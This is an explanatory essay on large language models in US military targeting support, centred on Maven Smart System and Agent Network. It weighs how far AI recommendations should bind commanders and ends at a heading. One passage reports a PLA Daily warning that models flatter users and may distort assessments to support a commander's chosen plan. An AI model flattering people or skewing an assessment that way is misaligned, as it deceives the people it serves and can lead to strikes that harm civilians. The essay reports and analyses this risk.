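# Generative AI in combat decision support, and how far its recommendations should bind human commanders

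## How generative AI enters military decisions, and what it means for advice to bind

Generative AI in combat decision support means using large language models, AI systems that produce text from patterns learned in training, to help military staffs read intelligence, propose targets and draft plans of attack. The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting and planning platform, which gained a language model in late 2024. US forces relied on the platform in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Officers still approve the strikes, but people disagree about how much that approval is worth when software has selected what the officers read and made decisions arrive faster. They also disagree about whether a commander should ever have to follow the software's advice.

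Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, and the Pentagon regulates such weapons under a separate policy, Directive 3000.09. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) defines an AI decision-support system by six functions: it ingests data, generates insights from them, lets users build their own displays, automates steps needed to carry out a decision, shares its knowledge base with other users, and connects directly to other military systems. Automating the steps that carry out a decision goes well beyond advice. Once a human approves, Maven can send the target data and the order to fire to an artillery unit without anyone retyping them. Without that approval step, much the same chain of software would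 select and engage a target, so the distance between decision support and an autonomous weapon can be small.

### From raw intelligence to a strike

Suppose a satellite photographs an unfamiliar cluster of vehicles beside a warehouse, and a US command suspects that the warehouse holds missiles. The command then follows the six-phase cycle in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American manual for joint targeting. The phases can overlap, and the first begins before the photograph is taken. In that phase, the commander sets objectives, priorities and the actions that forces may take against each type of target.

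Phase two is mostly target development, the work of identifying, checking and documenting a possible target before anyone approves a strike. An analyst opens an electronic folder on the warehouse and fills it with imagery, reports and an account of what the building does for the enemy. When the folder meets the required standard, the warehouse moves from a list of nominations to a list of candidates. Intelligence agencies can then vet it, but this step is optional. The Joint Chiefs want it only for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, because vetting everything would swamp the agencies. A board then validates the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A validated target joins the joint target list, or a restricted list if conditions apply to it. Hospitals, schools and other protected places belong on a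 separate no-strike list. Subordinate commanders then nominate validated targets for a given period, and the joint commander approves one prioritised list.

A generative model has more to do here than anywhere else in the cycle. It can condense hundreds of reports into a folder entry, or answer an analyst's questions about them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that Sean Batir, once Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has described language models that find patterns over time in thousands of detections from image-recognition software. Errors made at this stage can also carry into later ones. In phase four, targeting staff condense the folder again into a short brief for the planners, so the people who commit aircraft may be reading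 a summary of a summary.

In phase three, staff choose the means. Specialists called weaponeers use established models that account for the target's size, shape and hardness to work out which munition, and how many, would have the wanted effect. Trained staff estimate the collateral damage. A language model should not generate these figures itself, though it can run the proper calculator and write up the result. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect AI to assemble information at this stage on available weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling, but they do not think it can replace the judgement of mission planners. They see more promise in using AI to allocate aircraft across missions, but they compare that job to the routing software of parcel companies, which is a different technology from a chatbot.

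Military lawyers advise on target recommendations and decisions throughout the targeting process, including at validation, rather than in a separate phase. Among other things, they consider whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions, the practicable steps that the law of war requires to verify a target and spare civilians. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, the Pentagon has reportedly used AI in Iran to evaluate whether attacks on particular targets were legal. The report leaves open whether the AI was a search tool for finding the relevant rule or drafted opinions for lawyers to sign, which would be a far larger step.

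Phase four covers the commander's decision and the assignment of forces, and phase five covers mission planning and the strike. Planned air strikes take about 72 hours from guidance to execution, a timeline that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace to the Vietnam War. They think AI could write much of the air tasking order, the long and rigidly formatted document that assigns every flight. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said that human reviewers check planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Targets that turn up too late for the planned cycle go through a faster "dynamic" process, which leaves less time for planning and review.

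Phase six, combat assessment, determines whether the strike worked and whether the target needs another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco single out language models as a way to speed up damage assessment and the processing of mission reports. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes Maven as already able to review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If a model misreads a damage report, the error becomes part of the evidence for the next target list.

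### How the software answers a question

Maven combines several technologies in one interface, including three that do not require a language model. The oldest is image recognition, in which computer-vision models trained to spot particular objects draw yellow boxes around possible targets in drone and satellite footage. People then check the labels. The second combines databases and sensor feeds on a shared map. The version that US Central Command ran in 2024 drew on 179 data sources, according to reporting that CSIS cites. The third is an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could make a given strike, which users can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel.

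The generative layer is Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects a language model to the rest of the system. CSIS, working from unpublished Palantir documents, lists three of its tools. Maven Threads lets users work on documents they upload, Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants, and Maven Logic lets staff build language-model functions without writing code.

Judging claims about speed requires keeping the layers apart. The most quoted claim is that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched the output of a cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date that result to 2022, but Palantir did not announce its partnership with Anthropic, whose Claude was the first language model in the system, until November 2024. The comparison is therefore evidence for image recognition and well-joined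 data, not for generative AI. For language models, CSIS has only an anonymous official's estimate, taken from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, of a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

Palantir has not published the inner workings of Maven's language tools, but systems of this type share a standard design. An analyst types a question, such as "What has changed at the warehouse since Monday?" The software turns the question into a search, retrieves matching records, such as patrol reports, image detections and intercepted messages, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next token, given all the text so far, and picks one. This procedure does not check the finished answer against the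 records. Designers can add such a check, or make the software link each claim to its source.

An agent is a generative model that carries out a task in several steps, searching data and using other software as it goes. Instead of answering, the model may write a request in a fixed format, for example to run another search or to use the pairing tool to find which aircraft could reach the warehouse by dawn. Ordinary software executes the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the task is done or a limit stops it.

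Retrieval can miss a record or return a stale one. Albergotti's sources attribute the US strike on a school in Minab to stale records kept by people, with no language model involved. Composition can produce a hallucination, a fluent statement that the data do not support. Checking a summary against its sources will expose a hallucination but not an error in the sources, so the two problems need different remedies. With agents, an unsupported statement in an early step also becomes an input to later steps, where it looks like any other fact.

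Some engineers think hallucination is inherent to language models. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* summarises an argument for this view by Vishal Sikka, a former senior executive at the software company SAP. A language model can perform only a limited number of operations for each token, and some tasks provably need more. The model will still produce an answer to such a task, but without having done the necessary computation. The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to a model that works alone in a fixed number of tokens. A model that writes out long intermediate steps can perform more operations, and one that hands the calculation to other software may not need to perform them itself. The argument also does not give an error rate for the simpler task of summarising reports, which is most of what a targeting staff would ask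 for.

### Maven and Agent Network in the official accounts

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to military users. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered in a memo that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a standing line in the Pentagon's budget. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

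Officials have said less about what the language model does inside Maven. The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, which manages Maven, described it in one line on its website as a tool for fusing sensor data and detecting objects. According to CSIS, Palantir's documents list generative AI among six baseline capabilities. Outside accounts also differ. Klare writes that with Claude merged into Maven, commanders can generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises documents while Maven suggests the targets, and that language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. Both could be right if users request a list through the language model and an older component ranks the targets. The public record doesn't establish which component does the ranking, and a commander deciding how far to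 trust it would want to know.

The supplier is changing as well. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. That label obliges contractors to remove Claude from their military products. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide models on classified networks, but it was unclear when CSIS wrote its account which of these would run inside Maven. Whatever staff had learned about Claude's reliability would not automatically apply to its successor.

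It has also become harder to find out who is responsible for Maven. The office that manages it was renamed the Super Intelligence Office after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website lists only two leaders and that Pentagon spokespersons declined in November to confirm who directs Maven.

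Agent Network is the newer system and the one built around agents. The Department of War, as the Pentagon has called itself since 2025, announced it in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, dates the unveiling to 25 June 2026. Agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's digital and AI office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The named contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller firm that makes software for coordinating agents.

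The announcement's most important statement about control is that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". This rules out a system that picks a target and attacks it without anyone's approval, but still allows one that finds the target, builds the case for it and puts it at the top of a commander's screen. The digital and AI office described a wide scope for the project, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. MeriTalk lists "predictive targeting" among the tasks that human-supervised agents would support. The department promises rigorous testing during development and fielding, but it published no results with the launch. A Pentagon intelligence security official not directly affiliated with the project was enthusiastic about agents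 in general, but told Defense One that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

### Six steps of binding strength

"A human decides" can describe very different arrangements. A recommendation's binding strength is how hard it is, in rules or in practice, for a commander to depart from it. This strength rises in six steps.

| Step | What reaches the commander | What it takes to depart from it |
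|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | A summary or an answer, with no proposal | Nothing; the decision is still to be made |
| 2. List of options | Several possible actions, in no order | Asking for something that is not on the list |
| 3. Ranked recommendation | Options in order, one of them preferred | Passing over the top choice |
| 4. Default | A decision that stands unless someone vetoes it | Noticing the problem and objecting in time |
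| 5. Refusal only with reasons | Advice that the rules expect the commander to take | A written justification on the record |
| 6. Execution without approval | Notice of an action, perhaps after the event | Switching the system off |

The uses officials describe for Maven and Agent Network fall within the first three steps, as does most of what human staffs do. Before an operation, a staff presents the commander with courses of action, or candidate plans. The Joint Targeting School (2017), which trains American targeting staff, teaches that a staff usually develops no more than three, compares them against agreed criteria and recommends one. It warns in its student guide that the comparison "should not be turned into a mathematical equation", because the important thing is to be able to tell the commander why one plan is better than another. A ranking by distance and fuel does not supply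 that reason. A language model can write a persuasive one, but it may not be the reason the plans were ranked that way.

Even unranked options constrain commanders. A commander with three plans and twenty minutes to decide will probably choose one of the three, whoever drew them up. Information on its own constrains least, but a summary that omits the family living beside a warehouse still heavily influences the decision whether to strike it.

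The upper steps already have military precedents. American commanders work under something close to step five, though it applies to procedure. The Joint Chiefs require them to follow the targeting manual unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise, but they don't have to record their reasons. Advice about a particular target binds them much less. If intelligence agencies vet a target and raise doubts, the commander still has full authority to strike it. Step six is also in use. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which since the 1980s have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switch that mode on. Those systems used expert-system software, an older, rule-based kind of AI, and they face a narrower problem than choosing what to bomb.

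Advice can also bind in only one direction. If the expected collateral damage from a strike exceeds a set threshold, the manual requires the decision to go up to the secretary of defense or the president. The local commander can then no longer approve the strike but can still decide against it. A rule for software could likewise give its warnings more force than its target nominations.

Advice can bind in practice even when no rule makes it binding, and time pressure is the most obvious cause. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said at the conference Harper covered that US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Each target may have had more than four minutes of review, since many staffs work in parallel and Central Command had been compiling target lists for decades. But if proposals arrive faster and the number of reviewers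 doesn't grow, reviewers have less time for each one, and at some point they can do little more than stop clear mistakes. A system that is officially at step three then works like one at step four. Albergotti reports the worry that reviewers may yield to pressure and approve targets without the time to vet them for danger to civilians. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality".

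Amaral attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. An officer shows this bias by following a wrong recommendation when evidence of the error is available. Commentators often apply the term to any heavy reliance on software, but relying on a tool that is usually right is not a bias, and an officer who agrees with nearly every recommendation may simply be getting good ones. Time pressure is a separate problem, because a reviewer with no time to look for contrary evidence will miss it however sceptical they are.

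Career risk could bind officers to the system's advice just as a written rule would. If an officer overrides the system and is wrong, the record shows that the software was right. An officer who makes the same mistake by following the system can point to its recommendation and to everyone else who relied on it. If promotion boards and investigators see things that way, officers risk their careers by refusing the advice, even if no regulation penalizes refusal. This argument rests on incentives, and it would take evidence from inside the commands to show how strong the effect is. The opposite pressure comes from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice after seeing it err, even when it does better than people. The same ranked list might strongly influence a hurried newcomer but barely influence a colleague who saw the system make a mistake last week.

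## The case for wide use with a human making the final decision

The US Department of War allows software to recommend anything from a campaign plan to the bombing of a single building, provided that a person makes the final decision. These recommendations do not formally bind the commander.

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* telling the Department of War to become an "AI-first" fighting force, to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days. He also ordered a new board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The unclassified text does not require a human to approve a strike, but Hegseth also issued a classified annex, which may require it.

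Officials later added the condition that humans make the final decision. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who oversaw the war as head of US Central Command, as promising in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". When the Department of War launched Agent Network in June, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, promised "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would obey existing law but would not let suppliers decide how it uses their models.

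Some retired commanders hold much the same view. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. His standard is whether commanders keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

Palantir supports wide use with a human making the final decision. *Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls*, a news site's summary, reports that Palantir executive Louis Mosley told the BBC that a human makes the final decision. It also describes Maven as able to suggest how much force to use. Palantir has a commercial interest in this position, which leaves it free to sell software for every stage of targeting and puts the responsibility for a bad strike on the customer.

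Supporters compare the software with the staffs that militaries have now, rather than with a perfect staff. Stanley told a conference in September that the way the military has always worked is "the most risky course of action", as Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports. The comparison is fair because human staffs also miss reports and misjudge buildings, and a commander who refuses the software still has to rely on somebody's summary.

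### Too much data and too little time

Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it. In *Written Statement for the Record*, his May testimony to a House subcommittee, Stanley (2026) described the same problem from the analysts' side. When Project Maven began, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Stanley argued that better image recognition alone did not solve this, because analysts still had to switch between eight disconnected screens and paste the results into slides.

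The strongest part of the case is that models can read reports that would often otherwise go unread. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* says that Maven's daily use of generative AI reached about 20 billion tokens during the Iran campaign. Spread over the roughly 50,000 users that Stanley counted in May, that is about 400,000 tokens each, well above the 250,000 a day that the outlet gives for a heavy individual user. Much of this text probably passed between pieces of software without a person reading it.

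But a fluent summary of all the reports gives no sign of what the model passed over, whereas a commander who knows that the staff left half the reports unread can allow for the gap. The argument also assumes that the software receives the relevant data. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's study, identifies access to data as the main obstacle in the two processes they examined, ammunition resupply and the planning of air sorties. Individual units keep much of the data the software would need in slides and homemade spreadsheets.

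The argument from speed is older than AI. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent has responded to the last change, so the opponent keeps acting on outdated information. Cooper made the same point about Iran when he said AI helped leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react".

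The official figures for this speed need careful reading. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but in the same statement said that the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. Cooper claimed only that AI tools can turn *processes* that took hours or days into seconds. If "seconds" covered the whole path from spotting a target to striking it, no officer would have time to open the file, and a human would not really be making the decision. The figure more likely describes single steps, such as running a search or matching a target to an aircraft. Neither said how long the people who approve strikes now spend on each one.

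That number matters because a staff can use the time it saves either to check each target more thoroughly or to strike more targets. Stanley said in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, that US forces used AI to deliver 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Hegseth's strategy also rewards speed. He ordered monthly reports on how fast the flagship projects deploy software and complete their operational cycles, and he tied future funding mainly to measures of usage and "mission impact". Those incentives give an office little reason to report that its officers slowed down to recheck targets.

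### Sparing civilians

Stanley argues on humanitarian grounds for pairing people with software. Both make mistakes when working alone, he told a technology conference in May, so the aim is a team in which software processes the data and a person supplies context and "legal intent". Breaking Defense reports his view that this would "drastically reduce the errors". He may have in mind errors like the outdated records behind the school strike in Minab. Software that kept comparing old target files with new imagery could, in principle, detect that a building had become a school.

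An officer and the software will do better together than either would alone only if their mistakes are at least partly independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the software misses signs of civilians at one target in ten, and that an officer working from the raw reports would also miss them at one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the signs at only one target in a hundred. But an officer who sees only the software's summary can't catch what it omits, so the pair will miss the signs at nearly one target in ten.

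The number of mistaken strikes also depends on how many strikes the military carries out. CSIS writes that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before Maven. If the error rate per strike halved while the number of strikes rose tenfold, there would be five times as many mistaken strikes. Supporters could reply that a faster campaign ends sooner, or that the military would have hit the same targets anyway, only more slowly. Either could be true of a particular war, but showing that would take evidence from that war.

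Better information spares civilians only if commanders use it for that purpose. In a June memo, Cooper reminded them of their duty to protect civilians and argued that a disciplined force that obeys the law is also more lethal. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) contrasts the memo with remarks in which Hegseth played down or disparaged traditional restraints on armed conflict. Cooper's spokesman called the memo a general reminder. The word "civilian" appears once in Hegseth's unclassified strategy, where it refers to the department's own employees. The humanitarian argument is serious, but it was not the public reason for the policy.

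### Rivals, and what China's military writes about AI in command

Military rivalry was one public reason for wide use. Hegseth described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend, though Hegseth did not define the word. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are aiming to replace humans with AI. His example, a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement, is an autonomous weapon and not a decision-support system.

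There is good evidence that China wants decision-support systems too. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. One sought help for commanders planning responses to "major international and domestic events". Another described a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so the PLA probably wanted prototypes. The requests show what the PLA wanted to buy, but not how much of it works.

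Chinese military writing is more cautious than American talk of an AI race suggests. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from PLA Daily, the official military newspaper. In 2018, 45 articles explicitly reserved the final decision in operations that use AI for a human commander. By 2025 the yearly count had reached 153, a 3.4-fold increase, while all coverage of AI grew 2.6-fold. The newspaper's usual reason is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Lim counted keywords and did not interpret each article by hand. The newspaper also prints only what the institution authorises, so the counts show the official line rather than what officers believe or do.

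China's official line differs from the American one. A PLA Daily article from New Year's Eve 2024 favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to DT Next. Agent Network does roughly the reverse, with software drafting the options and a person authorising the action. The Chinese model keeps the creative part of command with people but could give machines more freedom in carrying out attacks. Coffman's warning may therefore be right about some Chinese weapons, even if it is wrong about Chinese headquarters.

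PLA writers also worry about language models in particular. Liu, in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, describes a June 2026 PLA Daily article about how models tend to tell users what they want to hear. The article warned that a model could distort an assessment to support a plan the commander had already chosen, making miscalculation and collateral damage more likely. A flattering model leaves the commander formally in charge but removes the disagreement that a good staff would provide, whereas the usual fear is that software will overrule the commander's judgement.

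Another doubt concerns the data. PLA Daily articles discuss skewed training data at length, including the danger that a model will direct fire at secondary targets. Lim found no article that connected the problem to Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers, which give subordinates a reason to report only good news to their superiors. Software that relies on readiness reports would take in those falsehoods, while image recognition would be much less exposed. This matters more because Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA hopes decision-support systems will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, and the officers it trusts least would be supplying the data.

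The rivalry argument supports adopting the tools, but it doesn't settle the terms. China's published position also reserves the decision for humans, so an American commander who takes time to decide would be at no disadvantage against Chinese units that followed it, though they may not follow it in practice. Matching a rival's pace would also be unwise if the rival's systems run on false reports. Probasco and colleagues recommend countering Chinese decision-support systems while talking to Beijing about their responsible use. They think binding commitments are unlikely but hope for minimum technical standards.

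The argument from speed poses a deeper problem for supporters, because it is also an argument for removing the human. If the faster side wins and rivals will use every available second, then human approval is itself a delay. Supporters therefore need a reason other than speed to keep human approval, such as Deptula's appeal to human judgement or PLA Daily's appeal to responsibility.

### A smaller headquarters

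Some supporters want to redesign the military staff around the software. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that the American staff system, which follows a 200-year-old Napoleonic model, is too slow, and that large central headquarters are vulnerable to Chinese cyber, electronic and long-range attack. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) more cautiously proposes shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and leaving largely intact the part that coordinates the information and is accountable for it.

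Most of the cuts would fall on intelligence synthesis and on running estimates, the assessments each staff section continually updates to turn raw information into judgements the commander can use. An intelligence section now needs people to collect reports, reconcile them and rewrite the estimate whenever something changes. Software would do more of that, and a smaller group of more expert officers would weigh the result against the other sections' needs and defend it to the commander. Richards and Arrington base their case partly on a short trial at Nellis Air Force Base, where software drafted courses of action much faster than human planners. They concede that the vendor had prepared the data beforehand and that experienced planners still had to finish the work.

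They also concede that a smaller staff may make a headquarters less resilient. A smaller headquarters can disperse more easily and gives off fewer signals for an enemy to find. But headquarters survive a cut network link or the loss of a section chief partly because other people know the job, and a small staff may not have enough of those people. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) describes smaller command posts as more resilient, which is true if the main danger is being found. It is much less clear once the enemy has found the headquarters or jammed its links, because the software may fail just when the missing officers would have taken over.

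Richards and Arrington therefore want the Pentagon to test alternative designs in one headquarters. A good trial would include cutting the network partway through an exercise to find out whether the remaining staff could carry on. It should also test the division of labour between officers and software. Officers can answer for an estimate only if they know enough to find its mistakes, and many learn this by producing estimates when they are junior. A headquarters that stops producing estimates by hand may work well for some years on the experience of its older officers and then run short of people who can tell when the software is wrong.

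### What makes the final decision real

All four arguments depend on the person making the final decision being able to change the outcome. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises the related concern that militaries will give up human consideration for speed as the tools become routine.

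Supporters reply, reasonably in principle, that commanders have always relied on work they didn't do themselves, and that a general's approval is still meaningful when a captain wrote the brief. But the general can question the captain, send for the original report and ask another section for its view. To claim that approval of software's recommendations is equally meaningful, the department would have to show that approving officers have the time and access to check the basis for a recommendation, and that they can reject it without harming their careers.

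Targeting staffs could test human review by planting flawed nominations in exercises, at the tempo of the Iran campaign, and counting how many the approving officers stop. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. This would be a better test than counting approvals, which can't settle whether officers catch flawed nominations.

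## The case for letting some recommendations bind commanders

Planting errors in exercises would show whether officers approve bad recommendations. Officers can also fail by rejecting good ones, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s that professionals in other fields often do this and make worse decisions as a result. If that holds for targeting, some advice should be hard to refuse. The most developed proposals would let software stop an attack but leave the decision to launch one to people.

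### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 offenders. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favourable factors each offender had, and three prison psychiatrists gave their own opinions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe this as the earliest such comparison they know of. The psychologist Paul Meehl had reviewed about 20 of these studies in 1954 and found that the statistical method equalled or beat the experts in all of them.

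By 1996 Grove and Meehl had collected 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with a formula's. The formula did clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the experts did clearly better in 8. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their training and experience made almost no difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full report of this analysis, puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. One reason is that a formula gives each fact the same weight every time, while people weigh the same facts differently from case to case.

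Experts often reply that they need to depart from the formula when they know something it leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg. Grove and Meehl agree that anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. In less obvious cases, they point out, the studies imply that experts' departures from the formula on yes-or-no questions are usually wrong at least as often as they are right. Expert and formula score the same where they agree, so experts who were usually right when they disagreed would come out ahead overall, and they almost never do.

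A few of the experts' departures from the formula could still be sound even if many are poor, but Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two. If research did identify the sound ones, they would have experts overrule the formula only on clear-cut facts. By that standard, a commander could overrule a targeting recommendation because live video shows children walking into a supposed barracks, but not because of a vague unease about the file.

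*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. A rule that made refusal equally hard for everyone would waste the good judgement of that 10%. A command could try to identify its own best officers by recording how their overrides turned out, but few officers would face enough disputed strikes for the record to be reliable.

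Newer medical evidence is less favourable to formulas. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies of how well doctors and statistical models predict patients' outcomes. The models' median score for telling apart patients who would and wouldn't have a given outcome was 0.73, and the doctors' was 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 124 direct comparisons, 35 favoured the doctors, 31 favoured the models, and the rest showed no significant difference. The models did better in the four studies that compared calibration (whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time). Nearly all the studies had a high risk of bias, so this is weak evidence for either side, but it counts against assuming that formulas predict better than people.

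A language model may also not belong on the formula's side of these comparisons. Grove and his co-authors counted only procedures that always give the same prediction from the same data. Grove and Meehl also warn that a computer-printed interpretation is not automatically a statistical prediction. A language model's written assessment of a warehouse looks more like such an interpretation, and it can change when an analyst asks the same question twice. The case for deferring to a language model therefore has to rest on that model's own measured accuracy.

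### Refusing advice after seeing it fail

Algorithm aversion is one reason commanders might refuse good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to predict business students' performance from their application data. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though people's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's. The same happened when participants forecast air traffic by US state, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and they too were generally less willing to choose it than people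 who had never seen it perform.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) also found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. The model predicted school test results. Only 32% of people chose it when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each one by up to 10 percentile points. On average, they moved the forecasts by less than half the permitted amount. A targeting officer has no exact equivalent, but could change a strike's timing or munition, or ask for another look. Such freedom might lead officers to use good advice without a rule against refusing it.

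Aversion also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual case. Otherwise they preferred humans, and by a wider margin. Commanders who think every target is unique would probably lean towards refusing AI recommendations, though these studies don't show how they would behave with a queue of targets waiting.

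### When deferring costs more than it saves

Accuracy alone isn't enough to decide whether a model or a commander should prevail. For example, suppose both judge the same 1,000 cases, and the model is right in 900, the commander in 850 and both in 800.

| Invented example | Commander right | Commander wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 800 | 100 |
| Model wrong | 50 | 50 |

When the model and the commander are both right or both wrong, it makes no difference whose call prevails. In the remaining 150 calls, the model is right 100 times and the commander 50 times. A commander who always defers makes 100 errors in total, and one who never defers makes 150, so deferring looks better.

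Now suppose that each error caused by deferring does three times as much harm as each error caused by not deferring. Deferring causes 50 errors with 3 units of harm each, or 150 units. Not deferring causes 100 errors with 1 unit each, or 100 units. The commander should rely on their own judgement, although the model is still more accurate. Deferring is the better choice only if its errors are less than twice as harmful, because when only one of them is right, the model is right twice as often as the commander.

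Which error does more harm depends largely on what the software recommends. If all 1,000 calls are recommendations to strike, deferring wrongly means hitting something the commander would have spared, while refusing wrongly means leaving a legitimate target standing. If a wrongful strike is three times as bad as a missed target, the 50 wrongful strikes from deferring count as 150 and the 100 missed targets from refusing count as 100, so the commander should not defer. If the calls are instead warnings to hold fire, with the same accuracy, deferring leads to 50 missed targets, which count as 50, and refusing leads to 100 wrongful strikes, which count as 300. The same accuracy therefore justifies making the warnings binding while leaving the commander free to reject every recommendation to strike.

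The factor of three is a moral and military judgement that the software cannot make. The best general reason for it is that a force that holds fire can often strike the target the next day, but it can't undo a strike. That reason doesn't hold when a missile launcher is about to fire on a city, because waiting could lead to more deaths than a mistaken attack. A rule that makes warnings binding would need a way to handle such cases quickly.

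### Software that can stop an attack

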